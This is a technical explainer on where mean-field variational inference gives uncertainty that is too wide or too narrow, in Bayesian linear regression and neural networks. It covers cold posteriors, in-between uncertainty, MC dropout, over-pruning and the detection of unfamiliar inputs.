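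This return to the prior requires the total information in the observations to stay fixed as d grows, which the proof by Odgers and colleagues assumes. If the inputs were (1, 1, …, 1) without the division by √d, each observation would add 1 to the precision of every weight. The mean-field variance would then be 0.1 for any d, so the approximation would still reflect the data. But its predictive variance at a training input would be 0.1d, while the exact one would never exceed 0.11, so R would grow without limit.

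### Correcting the width with a temperature

One crude remedy is to make q narrower. A temperature T changes the posterior to

$$p_T(w\mid D)\propto\big[p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\big]^{1/T}$$

Values of T below 1 give a "cold" posterior, which is narrower than the exact one, and values above 1 give a "warm" posterior, which is wider. For a Gaussian posterior, the mean stays the same and T multiplies the covariance matrix. Odgers and colleagues show that T also multiplies every mean-field variance. The mean-field predictive variance at x therefore equals the exact one when T = 1/R(x).

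| Weights, d | Best T, observed direction | Best T, perpendicular directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 5.5 |
| 1,024 | 0.10 | 1.01 |

The approximation overstates the predictive variance for familiar inputs, so a cold posterior works better for them, while a warm posterior or no change works better for unfamiliar inputs. Changing the temperature T scales all the variances by the same factor, so no single temperature suits both kinds of input or restores the difference between them that a detector needs.

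Odgers and colleagues confirmed this pattern in simulations with 2 and 1,024 weights, averaging over 10,000 repetitions. They scored each temperature by the negative log-likelihood of test data, which is lower when the model gives the observed values higher probability. On familiar inputs, cooling helped in both cases, but far more with 1,024 weights. Cooling past the best temperature did only slight harm, because it moved the model towards a single estimate of the weights with no uncertainty, and the exact variance was itself close to zero. On inputs perpendicular to the data, warming helped with 2 weights, and the best temperature was about 1 with 1,024.

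The penalty depends on how large the parameter uncertainty is compared with the noise. In the example with nine observations and noise variance 1, the exact total variance of a new y at a familiar input is 1.1. With 2 weights, the approximation gives 1.18, which lowers expected log-likelihood by about 0.001 nats per test point. Ignoring parameter uncertainty altogether would lower it by 0.002. With 1,024 weights, the approximation gives 1.99 and lowers it by 0.073, about thirty times the loss from ignoring parameter uncertainty.

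If the data determine the parameters well, temperature hardly affects predictions of y. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, proved this for posteriors that concentrate around one parameter setting as data accumulate, whether or not the model is correct. They raised the likelihood to powers from 0.01 to 100, where the power acts much like 1/T, and found almost no difference in accuracy at moderate sample sizes. They add that Bayesian neural networks never meet the conditions of their proof.

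### Tests on curved functions and real data

A linear model can fit curves if its inputs are functions of the original variable. Odgers and colleagues used bell-shaped radial basis functions centred at different points. In this model, a familiar input is one whose vector of function values resembles those of the training data.

They first fitted the function sinc(x) with 16 and with 1,024 basis functions. The functions were wide compared with the spacing of the data, so they overlapped heavily and the data lay close to a few directions. The exact posterior gave nearly the same predictions in both cases. The mean-field approximation agreed with it for 16 functions but had far too much variance near the data for 1,024.

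They then used regression datasets from the public UCI repository, with 500 basis functions. For each of 15 random splits, they sorted the data by one feature, set aside one end as unfamiliar inputs, and divided the rest into training and familiar test data. They tested which of 100 temperatures brought the mean-field predictions closest to the exact ones, according to several measures of distance. On every dataset and measure, the best temperature for training and familiar test inputs was below 1. The best temperature for unfamiliar inputs was always higher than for familiar ones, and often above 1.

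These experiments estimated the noise level from the training data but used the same estimate for the exact and approximate posteriors, so the results isolate the error that the approximation causes. They do not show which temperature gives the best predictions of the actual test values, which also depends on whether the model is right.

The evidence is thinner for neural networks. Odgers and colleagues trained two small networks on a sine-shaped curve using IVON, an optimiser that fits a mean-field Gaussian over the weights. Both networks had two layers, with 16 units per layer in one and 512 in the other. Both fitted the curve reasonably well, but the larger network had clearly wider uncertainty bands around the data. There was no exact posterior for comparison, so the test cannot show that those bands were too wide. In their conference slides, they call the extension to deep learning a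 conjecture, though *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2021) proves a related return to the prior for some very wide networks.

### The cold posterior effect

The theory may help explain an earlier puzzle. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) sampled the weights of an image classifier and a text classifier at different temperatures. At T = 1, which Bayes' rule prescribes, both predicted worse than ordinarily trained networks. The image classifier improved markedly below T = 0.1, and the text classifier did best between about 0.01 and 0.2. They named this the cold posterior effect. If the model is right and the inference accurate, T = 1 should be best, so the effect means that the prior, the likelihood or the inference is flawed.

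Researchers who used variational inference were already making a similar adjustment, often without explaining why. Wenzel and colleagues list papers that multiply the KL term of the ELBO by factors between 1/2 and 0.00001, which gives the data more weight relative to the prior. This differs slightly from a cold posterior because it sharpens only the likelihood. In linear regression it also moves the mean of q away from the exact posterior mean, so Odgers and colleagues prefer to cool the likelihood and prior together when the aim is to match the exact predictions.

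The mean-field error explains at most part of the effect. Wenzel and colleagues drew samples with a Markov chain method, which does not assume the weights are independent, so missing correlations cannot explain their results. Odgers and colleagues present their mechanism as an additional cause that operates even when the prior and likelihood are exactly right.

The effect can arise even with exact inference. In *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) drew 100 points from a Gaussian process with noise of standard deviation 0.1 and computed the posterior exactly. T = 1 was best when they set the model's noise level correctly, a cold posterior was best when they set it ten times too high, and a warm one was best when they set it ten times too low. They argue that standard image datasets have reliable labels, while the usual priors for neural networks imply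 that the labels are quite noisy. Cooling would then compensate for overestimated aleatoric uncertainty.

Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, traces the mismatch to how people curate the datasets. Suppose an image enters the dataset only if S labellers independently agree on its label. The probability of all S people choosing a label is the probability of one person choosing it, raised to the power S, which sharpens the likelihood in the same way as a temperature of 1/S. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, produced a cold posterior effect by simulating such curation but did not find one in a real curated dataset.

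Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images such as shifted or mirrored ones, is another possible cause of the cold posterior effect. Izmailov and colleagues reran the image experiment of Wenzel and colleagues without augmentation, and the effect disappeared. Kapoor and Maddox (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, explain that the usual way of including the altered copies softens the likelihood and leaves the model underconfident. They matched or exceeded the benefit of cooling with a likelihood that has an explicit setting for label noise. Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, treated augmentation in a proper Bayesian way and still found the effect.

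The text classifier used no augmentation, so the cause there must have been something else. Inaccurate sampling is plausible, because when Izmailov and colleagues sampled a text classifier of the same design with HMC, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood of all the temperatures they tried.

The prior matters more when data are scarce, because it stays fixed while the likelihood gains a factor with every observation. Noci and colleagues therefore tested the prior's role in the cold posterior effect by training on random subsets of different sizes, and their results linked the effect strongly to the prior. They could reproduce the effect with any one of artificial curation, data augmentation or a poor prior, and they do not expect a single fix.

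In most of these accounts, the posterior at T = 1 fits the data too loosely. Zhang, Wu, Ortega and Masegosa prove in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) that the effect occurs only when the Bayesian posterior underfits. The mean-field error in linear regression is an example, because it adds too much variance at the training inputs. According to a related theory in *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022), the KL term can overwhelm the data in mean-field networks with many more units than observations, unless cooling reduces its weight.

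Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested whether the inference method changes the strength of the cold posterior effect. They trained networks on three image datasets without augmentation, using four families of prior and temperatures from 1 down to 0.0000001. The prior family made little difference. Lowering the temperature clearly improved two mean-field methods, IVON and Bayes by Backprop. It mattered much less for methods that train several networks and push them apart, which need not treat the weights as independent. Results varied for the Laplace approximation with a diagonal curvature matrix, which makes the same error as mean-field inference when the posterior is Gaussian.

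The linear theory predicts this pattern, but Cheng and colleagues measured predictive performance, not the distance from an exact posterior, so other differences between the methods could also explain it. Even at their best temperatures, the two mean-field methods performed worst of those tested. The experiment used no unfamiliar images and no temperature above 1, so the prediction that unfamiliar inputs favour a warm posterior remains untested on these networks.

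## What happens in neural networks?

In a neural network with one hidden layer, a mean-field approximation cannot give much higher uncertainty between two groups of training inputs than at the groups themselves, although the exact posterior can. With two or more hidden layers, mean-field distributions with the right uncertainty exist, but variational inference did not find them in tests on small regression problems. Most of this work dates from 2019 to 2022. Odgers and colleagues' 2026 theory of linear regression predicts a similar pattern, but its proofs do not cover neural networks, because their output is not linear in the weights.

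### A gap between two groups of inputs

In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant called a bias, and applies an activation function ψ. The output is a weighted sum of the results:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i}w_i\,\psi\big(a_i(x)\big)+b,\qquad a_i(x)=\sum_{d}u_{id}\,x_d+v_i$$

Here, u and v are the input weights and biases, and w and b are the output weights and bias. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), ψ(a) = max(0, a), is a common activation function.

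Suppose the training inputs form two groups with a gap between them. Many functions fit both groups but disagree inside the gap, so a good approximation should give more uncertain predictions there. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) named this property in-between uncertainty in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* and found that mean-field variational inference lacked it.

Three ReLU units are enough to show the difficulty. Let f(x) = w₁ψ(x + 1) + w₂ψ(x) + w₃ψ(x − 1). If the output weights are s, −2s and s, the function is a triangular bump of height s at x = 0 and is zero outside the interval from −1 to 1. If s is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the weights have variances 1, 4 and 1 and are perfectly correlated. The table compares this distribution with one that has the same variances but independent weights.

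| x | Variance of f, correlated weights | Variance of f, independent weights |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 26 |

When the weights are independent, their changes don't cancel, so the uncertainty inside the gap spreads to every input on its right. The only way to remove the variance at x = 2 is to shrink the variances of the weights, which also removes the uncertainty in the gap. For these three units, the variance at 0 is at most a ninth of the variance at 2. In general, a network can fit both groups and remain uncertain between them only if changes in some parameters offset changes in others.

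### A bound for one hidden layer

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2020), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, turned this observation into a theorem. It applies to any ReLU network with one hidden layer and a mean-field Gaussian distribution over its weights and biases. Take two inputs p and q, and a third input r on the straight segment between them. Then

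$$\operatorname{Var}[f(r)]\le\operatorname{Var}[f(p)]+\operatorname{Var}[f(q)]$$

if either of these conditions holds:

- the segment passes through the origin, and r is closer to the origin than both p and q
- the segment is parallel to a coordinate axis and crosses the plane where that coordinate is zero, and r is closer to that plane than both p and q

If the standard deviation is 0.1 at p and at q, it can be at most 0.14 anywhere on the stretch the theorem covers. The bound comes from the family of distributions alone, so a better optimiser or a different prior won't remove it. It also applies to other methods that use the same family, such as the Laplace approximation with a diagonal curvature matrix.

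The proof splits the variance with the law of total variance, conditioning on the input weights and biases, θ:

$$\operatorname{Var}[f(x)]=\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}[f(x)\mid\theta]\big]+\operatorname{Var}\big[\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid\theta]\big]$$

Once θ is fixed, only the output weights and bias are random. They are independent, so their variances simply add:

$$\operatorname{Var}[f(x)\mid\theta]=\sum_i\operatorname{Var}[w_i]\,\psi\big(a_i(x)\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}[b]$$

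Along any line in x, each ψ(aᵢ)² is zero on one side of some point and a rising parabola on the other, so it is convex. A sum or average of convex functions is also convex, and on any segment a convex function never exceeds the larger of its two end values. Correlated output weights would add a term 2 Cov(wᵢ, wⱼ)ψ(aᵢ)ψ(aⱼ) to the variance for each pair of units, and these terms can be negative. In the bump example, they cancel all the variance outside the gap.

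The second part of the variance is a sum over units of E[wᵢ]² Var[ψ(aᵢ)], because the units' input weights are independent. These terms need not be convex, but along the lines the theorem covers, the variance of aᵢ is smallest at the origin or the coordinate plane and grows in both directions. Foong and colleagues show that each unit's variance at r is therefore no larger than its variance at one end, which depends on whether the unit's average response rises or falls along the line. This end may differ between units, so the bound is the sum of the variances at both ends.

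### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout also does this when the network makes predictions, and uses the spread of the outputs as a measure of model uncertainty. It is usually justified as a form of variational inference, although its objective is not strictly an ELBO.

If the method drops hidden units but not inputs, the input weights are fixed and the second part of the variance disappears. With dropout probability p, the variance of a network with one hidden layer is

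$$\operatorname{Var}[f(x)]=p(1-p)\sum_i w_i^2\,\psi\big(a_i(x)\big)^2$$

This variance is convex everywhere, so between two inputs it never exceeds the larger of the variances at those inputs. This holds wherever the inputs lie relative to the origin. If the method also drops inputs, convexity fails, but the variance at the origin still cannot exceed the largest variance among any set of points that surround it.

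Dropping inputs causes another problem, which adding layers does not fix. Consider a network with a single input, x. With probability p that input is dropped, and the output is then the same for every x. The network therefore cannot give different predictions at two values of x with very low uncertainty at both. Foong and colleagues prove that if the standard deviation is below ε at two values of x, the mean predictions there differ by at most 2ε√(2/p). With p = 0.05, two predictions that differ by 1 require a standard deviation of at least about 0.08 at one of those values, however much data the network was trained on. With many inputs, this bound soon becomes too weak to matter, except for pairs of points that differ in only one coordinate.

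MC dropout also does not always become more certain with more data. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer showed in 2018 that duplicating the dataset leaves the method's predictive distribution unchanged, and that in linear models its uncertainty does not fall as data are added if the dropout rate and regularisation strength stay fixed.

### Is the missing uncertainty in the exact posterior?

A convex predictive variance can be correct. The exact variance is convex in every Bayesian linear regression, including the line through three points. The theorems therefore show a fault in the approximation only if the exact posterior of a network has in-between uncertainty.

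Foong and colleagues placed two clusters of data in a two-dimensional input space and fitted a network with 50 hidden units. They used HMC and the infinite-width Gaussian process as references for the exact posterior. The two gave almost indistinguishable results, and both were markedly less certain between the clusters than at them. Mean-field variational inference and MC dropout were as confident between the clusters as at the data. In a five-dimensional input space with randomly placed clusters, where the mean-field theorem does not apply to most lines, both methods were often more confident between the clusters than at them.

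The earlier paper by Foong and colleagues traces the failure to the output weights. They fixed the input weights of a small network and fitted only the output weights. The variance was convex when they treated the output weights as independent, but a full-covariance Gaussian gave extra uncertainty in the gap.

### Two hidden layers remove the bound but not the problem

With a second hidden layer, mean-field distributions can have almost any predictive variance. Foong and colleagues prove that a wide enough ReLU network with two hidden layers and a mean-field Gaussian distribution can simultaneously match any continuous mean function and any continuous, non-negative variance function on a bounded region as closely as one likes.

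The construction needs only two units in the second hidden layer. The earlier weights have almost no variance, so each of these units computes a nearly fixed function of the input. The first computes g(x), shifted by a constant to keep it positive, and the second computes √h(x). The first unit's output weight is almost exactly 1. The second unit's output weight has mean 0 and variance 1, so this unit adds h(x) to the output's variance without changing its mean. MC dropout can achieve the same if it does not drop inputs.

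The theorem does not imply that the best such distribution has a high ELBO. Under a prior with variance 1, a weight with mean 0 and variance v adds ½(v − 1 − ln v) to the KL term, which is 4.1 nats for a variance of 0.0001. A network with one input and two hidden layers of 50 units has 2,701 parameters, so giving them all this mean and variance would add about 11,000 nats. The extra uncertainty in the gap cannot increase the likelihood term, because there are no data there.

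Foong and colleagues tested whether variational inference would keep a good solution if it started from one. They first successfully trained a two-layer network to match the mean and variance of the reference posterior directly, without the ELBO. Then they gradually replaced that objective with the ELBO and trained for another 100,000 iterations. The in-between uncertainty disappeared, which suggests that the ELBO is at least partly responsible.

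They also measured the error at different depths with an overconfidence ratio, the reference standard deviation divided by the approximate one:

$$\gamma(x)=\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}_{\mathrm{GP}}[f(x)]}{\operatorname{Var}_{q}[f(x)]}}$$

They computed γ at 300 points on the line through the two clusters, for networks with one to ten hidden layers. HMC, which they could run only for one and two layers, stayed close to the ideal value of 1. For mean-field inference and MC dropout, γ was often around 10 between the clusters, so the variance there was about a hundred times too small, and adding layers did not help. At the clusters, γ was somewhat below 1, so these two methods were slightly underconfident there.

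The size of the errors depends on the prior. With a narrower prior, both methods were less overconfident between the clusters but more underconfident at the data, especially in deep networks. Many researchers give every weight a prior variance of 1. In a network with four hidden layers of 50 units, this implies a prior standard deviation of about 1,000 for the output at the origin. Foong and colleagues scaled their priors to avoid this.

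### Choosing which data to label

Active learning can use a model's predictive variance to choose which examples to label next. Foong and colleagues tested this on Naval, a dataset of 11,934 records about ships' propulsion systems, with 14 inputs. They started each model with five labelled points, then labelled the point with the highest predictive variance and retrained the model. They did this 50 times. The table gives the average test error over 20 repetitions, on a scale where always predicting the mean scores about 1. The "random" rows are for models whose added points were chosen at random.

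| Method and choice of points | 1 hidden layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, most uncertain | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian process, random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field, most uncertain | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Mean-field, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| MC dropout, most uncertain | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| MC dropout, random | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

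With one hidden layer, choosing by uncertainty cut the Gaussian process's error to a third of the random-choice error but made the mean-field network's error six times larger. With four layers, choosing by uncertainty no longer harmed the mean-field network but worked only about as well as random choice, while the Gaussian process kept its advantage.

The Naval inputs form clusters at different distances from the origin. The one-layer mean-field network's uncertainty was lowest in clusters near the origin that it had never sampled, and highest in distant clusters that it had already sampled heavily. It never labelled a point from the clusters nearest the origin. MC dropout also failed, because its uncertainty hardly fell around points it had already labelled and it kept returning to them.

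Naval is an unusual dataset. Foong and colleagues chose it because they had already seen active learning fail on it, and most of its variation is along one direction, so many points lie roughly between others. Even so, the contrast with the Gaussian process shows that the model could have chosen points well with accurate inference.

### The case for depth

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) argue in *Liberty or Depth* that the mean-field assumption matters much less in deep networks. Most applications rely on the distribution over predictions, which depends on products of weights from successive layers. Products that share a factor are correlated even if the individual weights are independent.

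In the two-weight regression example, the exact posterior has variance 0.1 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1), which no independent distribution over the two weights can represent. A network with an extra hidden layer can represent it with independent output weights. The layer has two linear units that compute (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, and the output is s times the first plus t times the second. The coefficients of x₁ and x₂ are then (s + t)/√2 and (s − t)/√2. If s and t are independent with variances 0.1 and 1, each coefficient has variance 0.55 and their covariance is −0.45, as in the exact posterior. This works because the hidden layer rotates the coordinates to the directions in which the posterior is independent.

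Farquhar and colleagues prove more general versions for networks without activation functions, whose weight matrices multiply into a single matrix. With at least three layers of independent weights, any two entries of this product can be correlated. Three layers can also reproduce every matrix variate Gaussian, a structured distribution that several more computationally demanding methods use to capture correlations. Farquhar and colleagues do not show that a deep network can reproduce every possible covariance, and a few layers probably have too few parameters to do so. Three layers of 16 × 16 independent weights have 1,536 means and variances, whereas one 16 × 16 layer with a full covariance matrix needs over 33,000 parameters.

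A network with ReLU-like activations is linear in a small region around any input, so the same reasoning applies there. The proof covers activations that are non-zero everywhere, such as the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero. Farquhar and colleagues also extend the existence result for two hidden layers from the mean and variance to the full predictive distribution at each input.

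Their most direct evidence comes from HMC. They sampled the posteriors of networks with one to ten hidden layers, each with about 1,000 weights, trained to separate two interlocking crescents of points. They then fitted two Gaussians to one peak of each posterior, one with a full covariance matrix and one with a diagonal matrix whose variances follow the precision-matching rule. The diagonal Gaussian was much worse than the full one in shallow networks, but the difference shrank rapidly with depth. The results for the deepest ReLU networks are weaker evidence, because the sampling became less reliable after about seven layers and accuracy fell to 75% at ten.

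On Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, full-covariance variational inference beat the mean-field version with one hidden layer but not with two or more. Neither HMC nor full covariances can be used on larger networks, so Farquhar and colleagues compared published results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the table, lower negative log-likelihood is better, and calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

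| Network | Method | Correlations between weights | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | VOGN | None | 67.4% | 1.37 | 0.029 |
| ResNet-18 | Noisy K-FAC | Some | 66.4% | 1.44 | 0.080 |
| DenseNet-161 | SWAG-Diag | None | 78.6% | 0.86 | 0.046 |
| DenseNet-161 | SWAG | Some | 78.6% | 0.83 | 0.020 |
| ResNet-152 | SWAG-Diag | None | 80.0% | 0.86 | 0.057 |
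| ResNet-152 | SWAG | Some | 79.1% | 0.82 | 0.028 |

Farquhar and colleagues consider these differences small and inconsistent, which is fair for accuracy, but in both SWAG comparisons the version without correlations has about twice the calibration error. SWAG fits its Gaussian to weights visited during training instead of maximising the ELBO, so those four rows provide little evidence about variational inference. Only the two ResNet-18 rows compare variational methods.

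### Different tests, different answers

The two groups agree on the mathematics. Both prove that good mean-field distributions exist for networks with two hidden layers, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that the mean-field approximation can be harmful in small, shallow networks. The groups disagree about what counts as a good approximation and where to look for one.

Foong and colleagues compare the approximate posterior's predictive variance with that of a reference posterior under the same prior. They use small regression problems, where such a reference is available, and don't temper the posterior. Farquhar and colleagues evaluate approximations by test accuracy, log-likelihood and closeness to HMC samples of the weights, mostly on classification tasks and often with much larger networks.

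Farquhar's group also points out limits of the one-layer theorem. It bounds the variance of a regression output or a classifier's raw scores, but not of the class the classifier picks. It depends on where the origin lies, so shifting the inputs changes which segments it covers. For a general point in a box around the origin, the bound is the sum of the variances at all the corners. With 10 inputs there are 1,024 corners, so the variance in the middle could be far larger than at any corner. For images, which have thousands of inputs, the bound is so loose that it rules out almost nothing.

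In their earlier paper, Foong and colleagues sorted standard regression datasets by one input at a time and held out the middle third as the test set. Mean-field inference was among the best methods on ordinary random test sets. But on two of the datasets, energy and naval, it did about as badly on the held-out middle as an ordinary network with a single setting of the weights. Its log-likelihood there was dozens or hundreds of nats below that of a linearised Laplace approximation. Random test points resemble the training data, so a method can score well on them, including on ImageNet, and still be seriously overconfident in a gap between training points.

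Farquhar and colleagues found some in-between uncertainty in a deeper regression network. With three hidden layers of 100 units and 1,500 training points in two groups, mean-field inference was clearly less certain in the gap between them, though still more certain than HMC. This was a single run, and they had chosen a temperature of 65 after searching between 0.1 and 100 to balance the prior against the data. The result shows that variational inference can produce such uncertainty, but not that it does so without tuning.

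In the doctoral thesis *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, Farquhar (2022) used HMC samples published by Izmailov and colleagues to examine correlations between weights within layers. The weights were nearly uncorrelated in most of the text classifier's examined layers and in the image classifier's early layers. The image classifier's middle and later layers had more correlations. Some of these correlations may be estimation errors, since each run had only 150 to 240 samples for layers of up to 1,000 weights. HMC is also a less reliable reference for individual weights than for predictions.

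Farquhar concedes in his thesis that none of this shows that variational inference finds the good distributions, and that people rarely use mean-field inference in practice because its results are poor. He attributes part of the problem to optimisation. In D dimensions, almost every sample from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ lies about σ√D from the mean. With 10,000 weights and σ = 0.01, that distance is 1, a hundred times the standard deviation of any single weight. The samples are also far from each other, so they give noisy estimates of the gradient used in training. He proposed a distribution whose samples stay closer to the mean.

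Noisy gradients cannot be the whole explanation, because optimizing the ELBO moved a small network away from a good solution in the experiment by Foong and colleagues. The mean-field methods that Cheng and colleagues tested on image datasets in 2026 also performed poorly.

### Over-pruning

The KL term of the ELBO can also make a network stop using many of its units, an effect called over-pruning that Trippe and Turner described in 2017. The output weights of many hidden units concentrate at zero, and the input weights of those units return to the prior.

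Switching off a hidden unit can raise the ELBO because it reduces the KL term. Suppose a unit has 50 input weights with prior variance 1. If the data narrow each weight's variance to 0.1, each weight adds about 0.7 nats to the KL term, or 35 nats in total, even if their means stay at zero. Returning the weights to the prior removes this penalty, but the unit then computes a random function of the input, which would add noise to every prediction. Fixing the unit's output weight near zero suppresses that noise. An output weight with mean 0 and variance 0.01 adds only 1.8 nats, so switching off the unit raises the ELBO unless the unit improves the expected log-likelihood by more than about 33 nats.

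A pruned unit adds almost nothing to the predictive variance at any input, familiar or not. In *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) summarise earlier findings that pruning increases as the network grows relative to the task, and that simpler models where pruning can't occur often perform better.

### Very wide networks can ignore the data

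Coker and colleagues prove a more extreme result about the balance between the two parts of the ELBO. They assume Gaussian noise and an odd activation function, such as tanh, for which ψ(−a) = −ψ(a). As the network's width tends to infinity, the predictions of the best mean-field distribution converge to those of the prior, regardless of the data or the number of layers. The exact posterior instead converges to a Gaussian process posterior, which still fits the data.

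The proof first uses the fact that the prior is itself a mean-field distribution, so the best q must have at least as high an ELBO as the prior. The prior's ELBO converges to a constant as the network widens, and the expected log-likelihood has an upper bound, so the KL divergence between the best q and the prior stays below some constant at every width.

Second, a fixed KL divergence buys less and less as the width M grows. With an odd activation, the average output of every hidden unit under the prior is zero, so a non-zero mean prediction requires shifting both the input weights and the output weights away from zero. For one hidden layer and D inputs, and leaving out the output bias, this gives

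$$\big|\mathbb{E}_q[f(x)]\big|\le\frac{2\big(1+\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt{D}\big)}{\sqrt{M}}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

At an input of length √D, a mean prediction of 1 requires a divergence from the prior of at least 25 nats if the width is 10,000, and 250 nats if it is a million. Beyond some width, the improvement in fit is too small to offset this divergence. The mean and variance of the predictions then return to their prior values, so the predictions at the training inputs are as uncertain as they were before training.

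This argument depends on the input weights. *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* proved the result for the mean of a network with one hidden layer, and contrasted that network with a model whose input weights are drawn at random and then fixed. That model can add units without any further penalty for their input weights, so it can keep fitting the data at any width.

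The guarantee applies only to extremely wide networks. With one hidden layer, the proof requires the width to grow faster than the square of the number of observations, and each additional layer makes the requirement stricter. Coker and colleagues say their bounds are too loose for networks of ordinary size, but in their experiments the effect appeared at much smaller widths. With two observations at −1 and +1, a tanh-like network more than about 1,000 units wide had a mean prediction within about 0.01 of the prior mean. On two real datasets, one on the strength of concrete and one on how far wet concrete slumps, the error of tanh networks grew steadily with width.

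The theorem does not hold for ReLU, which is not an odd function. Under the prior, a ReLU unit's average output is positive and depends on the input. Shifting the mean of every output weight by 1/√M therefore changes the prediction by the same amount at any width, while adding only half a nat in total to the KL divergence from the prior. Coker and colleagues built a dataset that matches the resulting function. A ReLU network about four million units wide fitted it, while a network with an odd activation stayed at the prior. On the two-observation dataset, the very wide ReLU network also stayed close to the prior. On the other datasets, its distance from the prior shrank with width in some cases and grew in others, but the wider networks fitted the data worse in every case.

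## Does the shortfall make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect?

The shortfall can make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect, but only when the approximation changes how inputs rank by uncertainty. A mean-field approximation can rank inputs correctly even if all its variances are far too small. It can also rank them wrongly when the variance of every weight is exactly right.

### Equal and unequal shrinkage

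Shrinking every predictive variance by the same factor leaves the AUROC unchanged. The shrinkage matters only if the threshold is fixed in advance, for instance because an application cannot tolerate a standard deviation above 0.5. But people often set the threshold from the model's own scores on held-out familiar inputs, for example at the score that only 5% of those inputs exceed. That threshold shrinks along with the scores, so the detector flags the same inputs as before.

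Unfamiliar inputs become harder to detect when the variance shrinks more there than at familiar inputs, that is, when the ratio R(x) of mean-field to exact variance is lower there. In the example of the line through three points, the exact variance at x = 10 is 42 times that at x = 2, while the mean-field variance at x = 10 is only 13 times that at x = 2. A detector would still find x = 10 easily, but it would do much worse at negative x.

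| Observed input x | Exact variance at x | Exact variance at −x | Mean-field variance at x and at −x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 1.29 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 2.29 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 3.63 | 0.85 |

If the unfamiliar inputs are −1, −2 and −3, the exact variance is higher at each of them than at any of the observations, so its AUROC is 1. The mean-field variance depends only on x², so it gives both groups the same scores and its AUROC is 0.5.

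In a classifier, shrinking the variance by the same factor at every input can still change how the inputs rank, because the usual scores are not proportional to the variance. Consider a network with two classes, where the log-odds of one class are normally distributed under the posterior. The log-odds have mean 1 and variance 0.1 at a familiar input, and mean 2 and variance 25 at an unfamiliar one. Averaging over the posterior gives the more likely class a probability of 0.73 at the familiar input and 0.65 at the unfamiliar one, so a detector that flags low confidence ranks them correctly. If an approximation divides both variances by ten, the probabilities become 0.73 and 0.80, and the detector ranks them in the wrong order. Mutual information would still rank these two inputs correctly, because it measures only the disagreement between parameter settings.

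### Two directions with the same score

The two-weight example shows a failure that no choice of objective can repair. When the weights are independent, the predictive variance at an input is

$$\operatorname{Var}[f(x)]=v_1x_1^2+v_2x_2^2$$

Squaring removes the signs, so the observed direction (1, 1)/√2 and the unobserved direction (1, −1)/√2 both get a variance of (v₁ + v₂)/2, whatever v₁ and v₂ are. The exact posterior has a further term, 2 × (−0.45) × x₁x₂, which lowers the variance from 0.55 to 0.10 in the observed direction and raises it from 0.55 to 1.00 in the unobserved one. The table shows what a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would do under several distributions over the weights.

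| Distribution over the weights | Variance, observed direction | Variance, unobserved direction | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.10 | 1.00 | Unobserved direction only |
| q that minimises KL(q‖p) | 0.18 | 0.18 | Neither |
| The same q at temperature 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Neither |
| The same q at temperature 5.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Both |
| q that minimises KL(p‖q) | 0.55 | 0.55 | Both |

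The q in the last row has the correct variance for each weight, but it separates the directions no better than the others. The formula also holds for factors of any shape, so replacing the Gaussians would not help.

Real inputs vary in length as well as direction. If an input's position along either line follows a standard normal distribution, the exact variance separates the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.8, because inputs close to the origin have low variance in any direction. Every independent distribution still has an AUROC of 0.5.

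With more weights, more inputs share a score, because mean-field variance doesn't depend on the signs of an input's components. In a simulation with 1,024 weights, Odgers and colleagues used training inputs whose components were all equal and an unfamiliar input with half the signs flipped. A mean-field detector cannot distinguish the unfamiliar input from a familiar one of the same length, although the exact posterior gives the unfamiliar input the same variance as the prior does.

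### Why a neural network may escape, and why it may not

This failure depends on the coordinates in which the approximation assumes the weights are independent. If the network includes the extra hidden layer from the argument for depth, which computes (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, the mean-field approximation over the output weights is exact and ranks the directions correctly.

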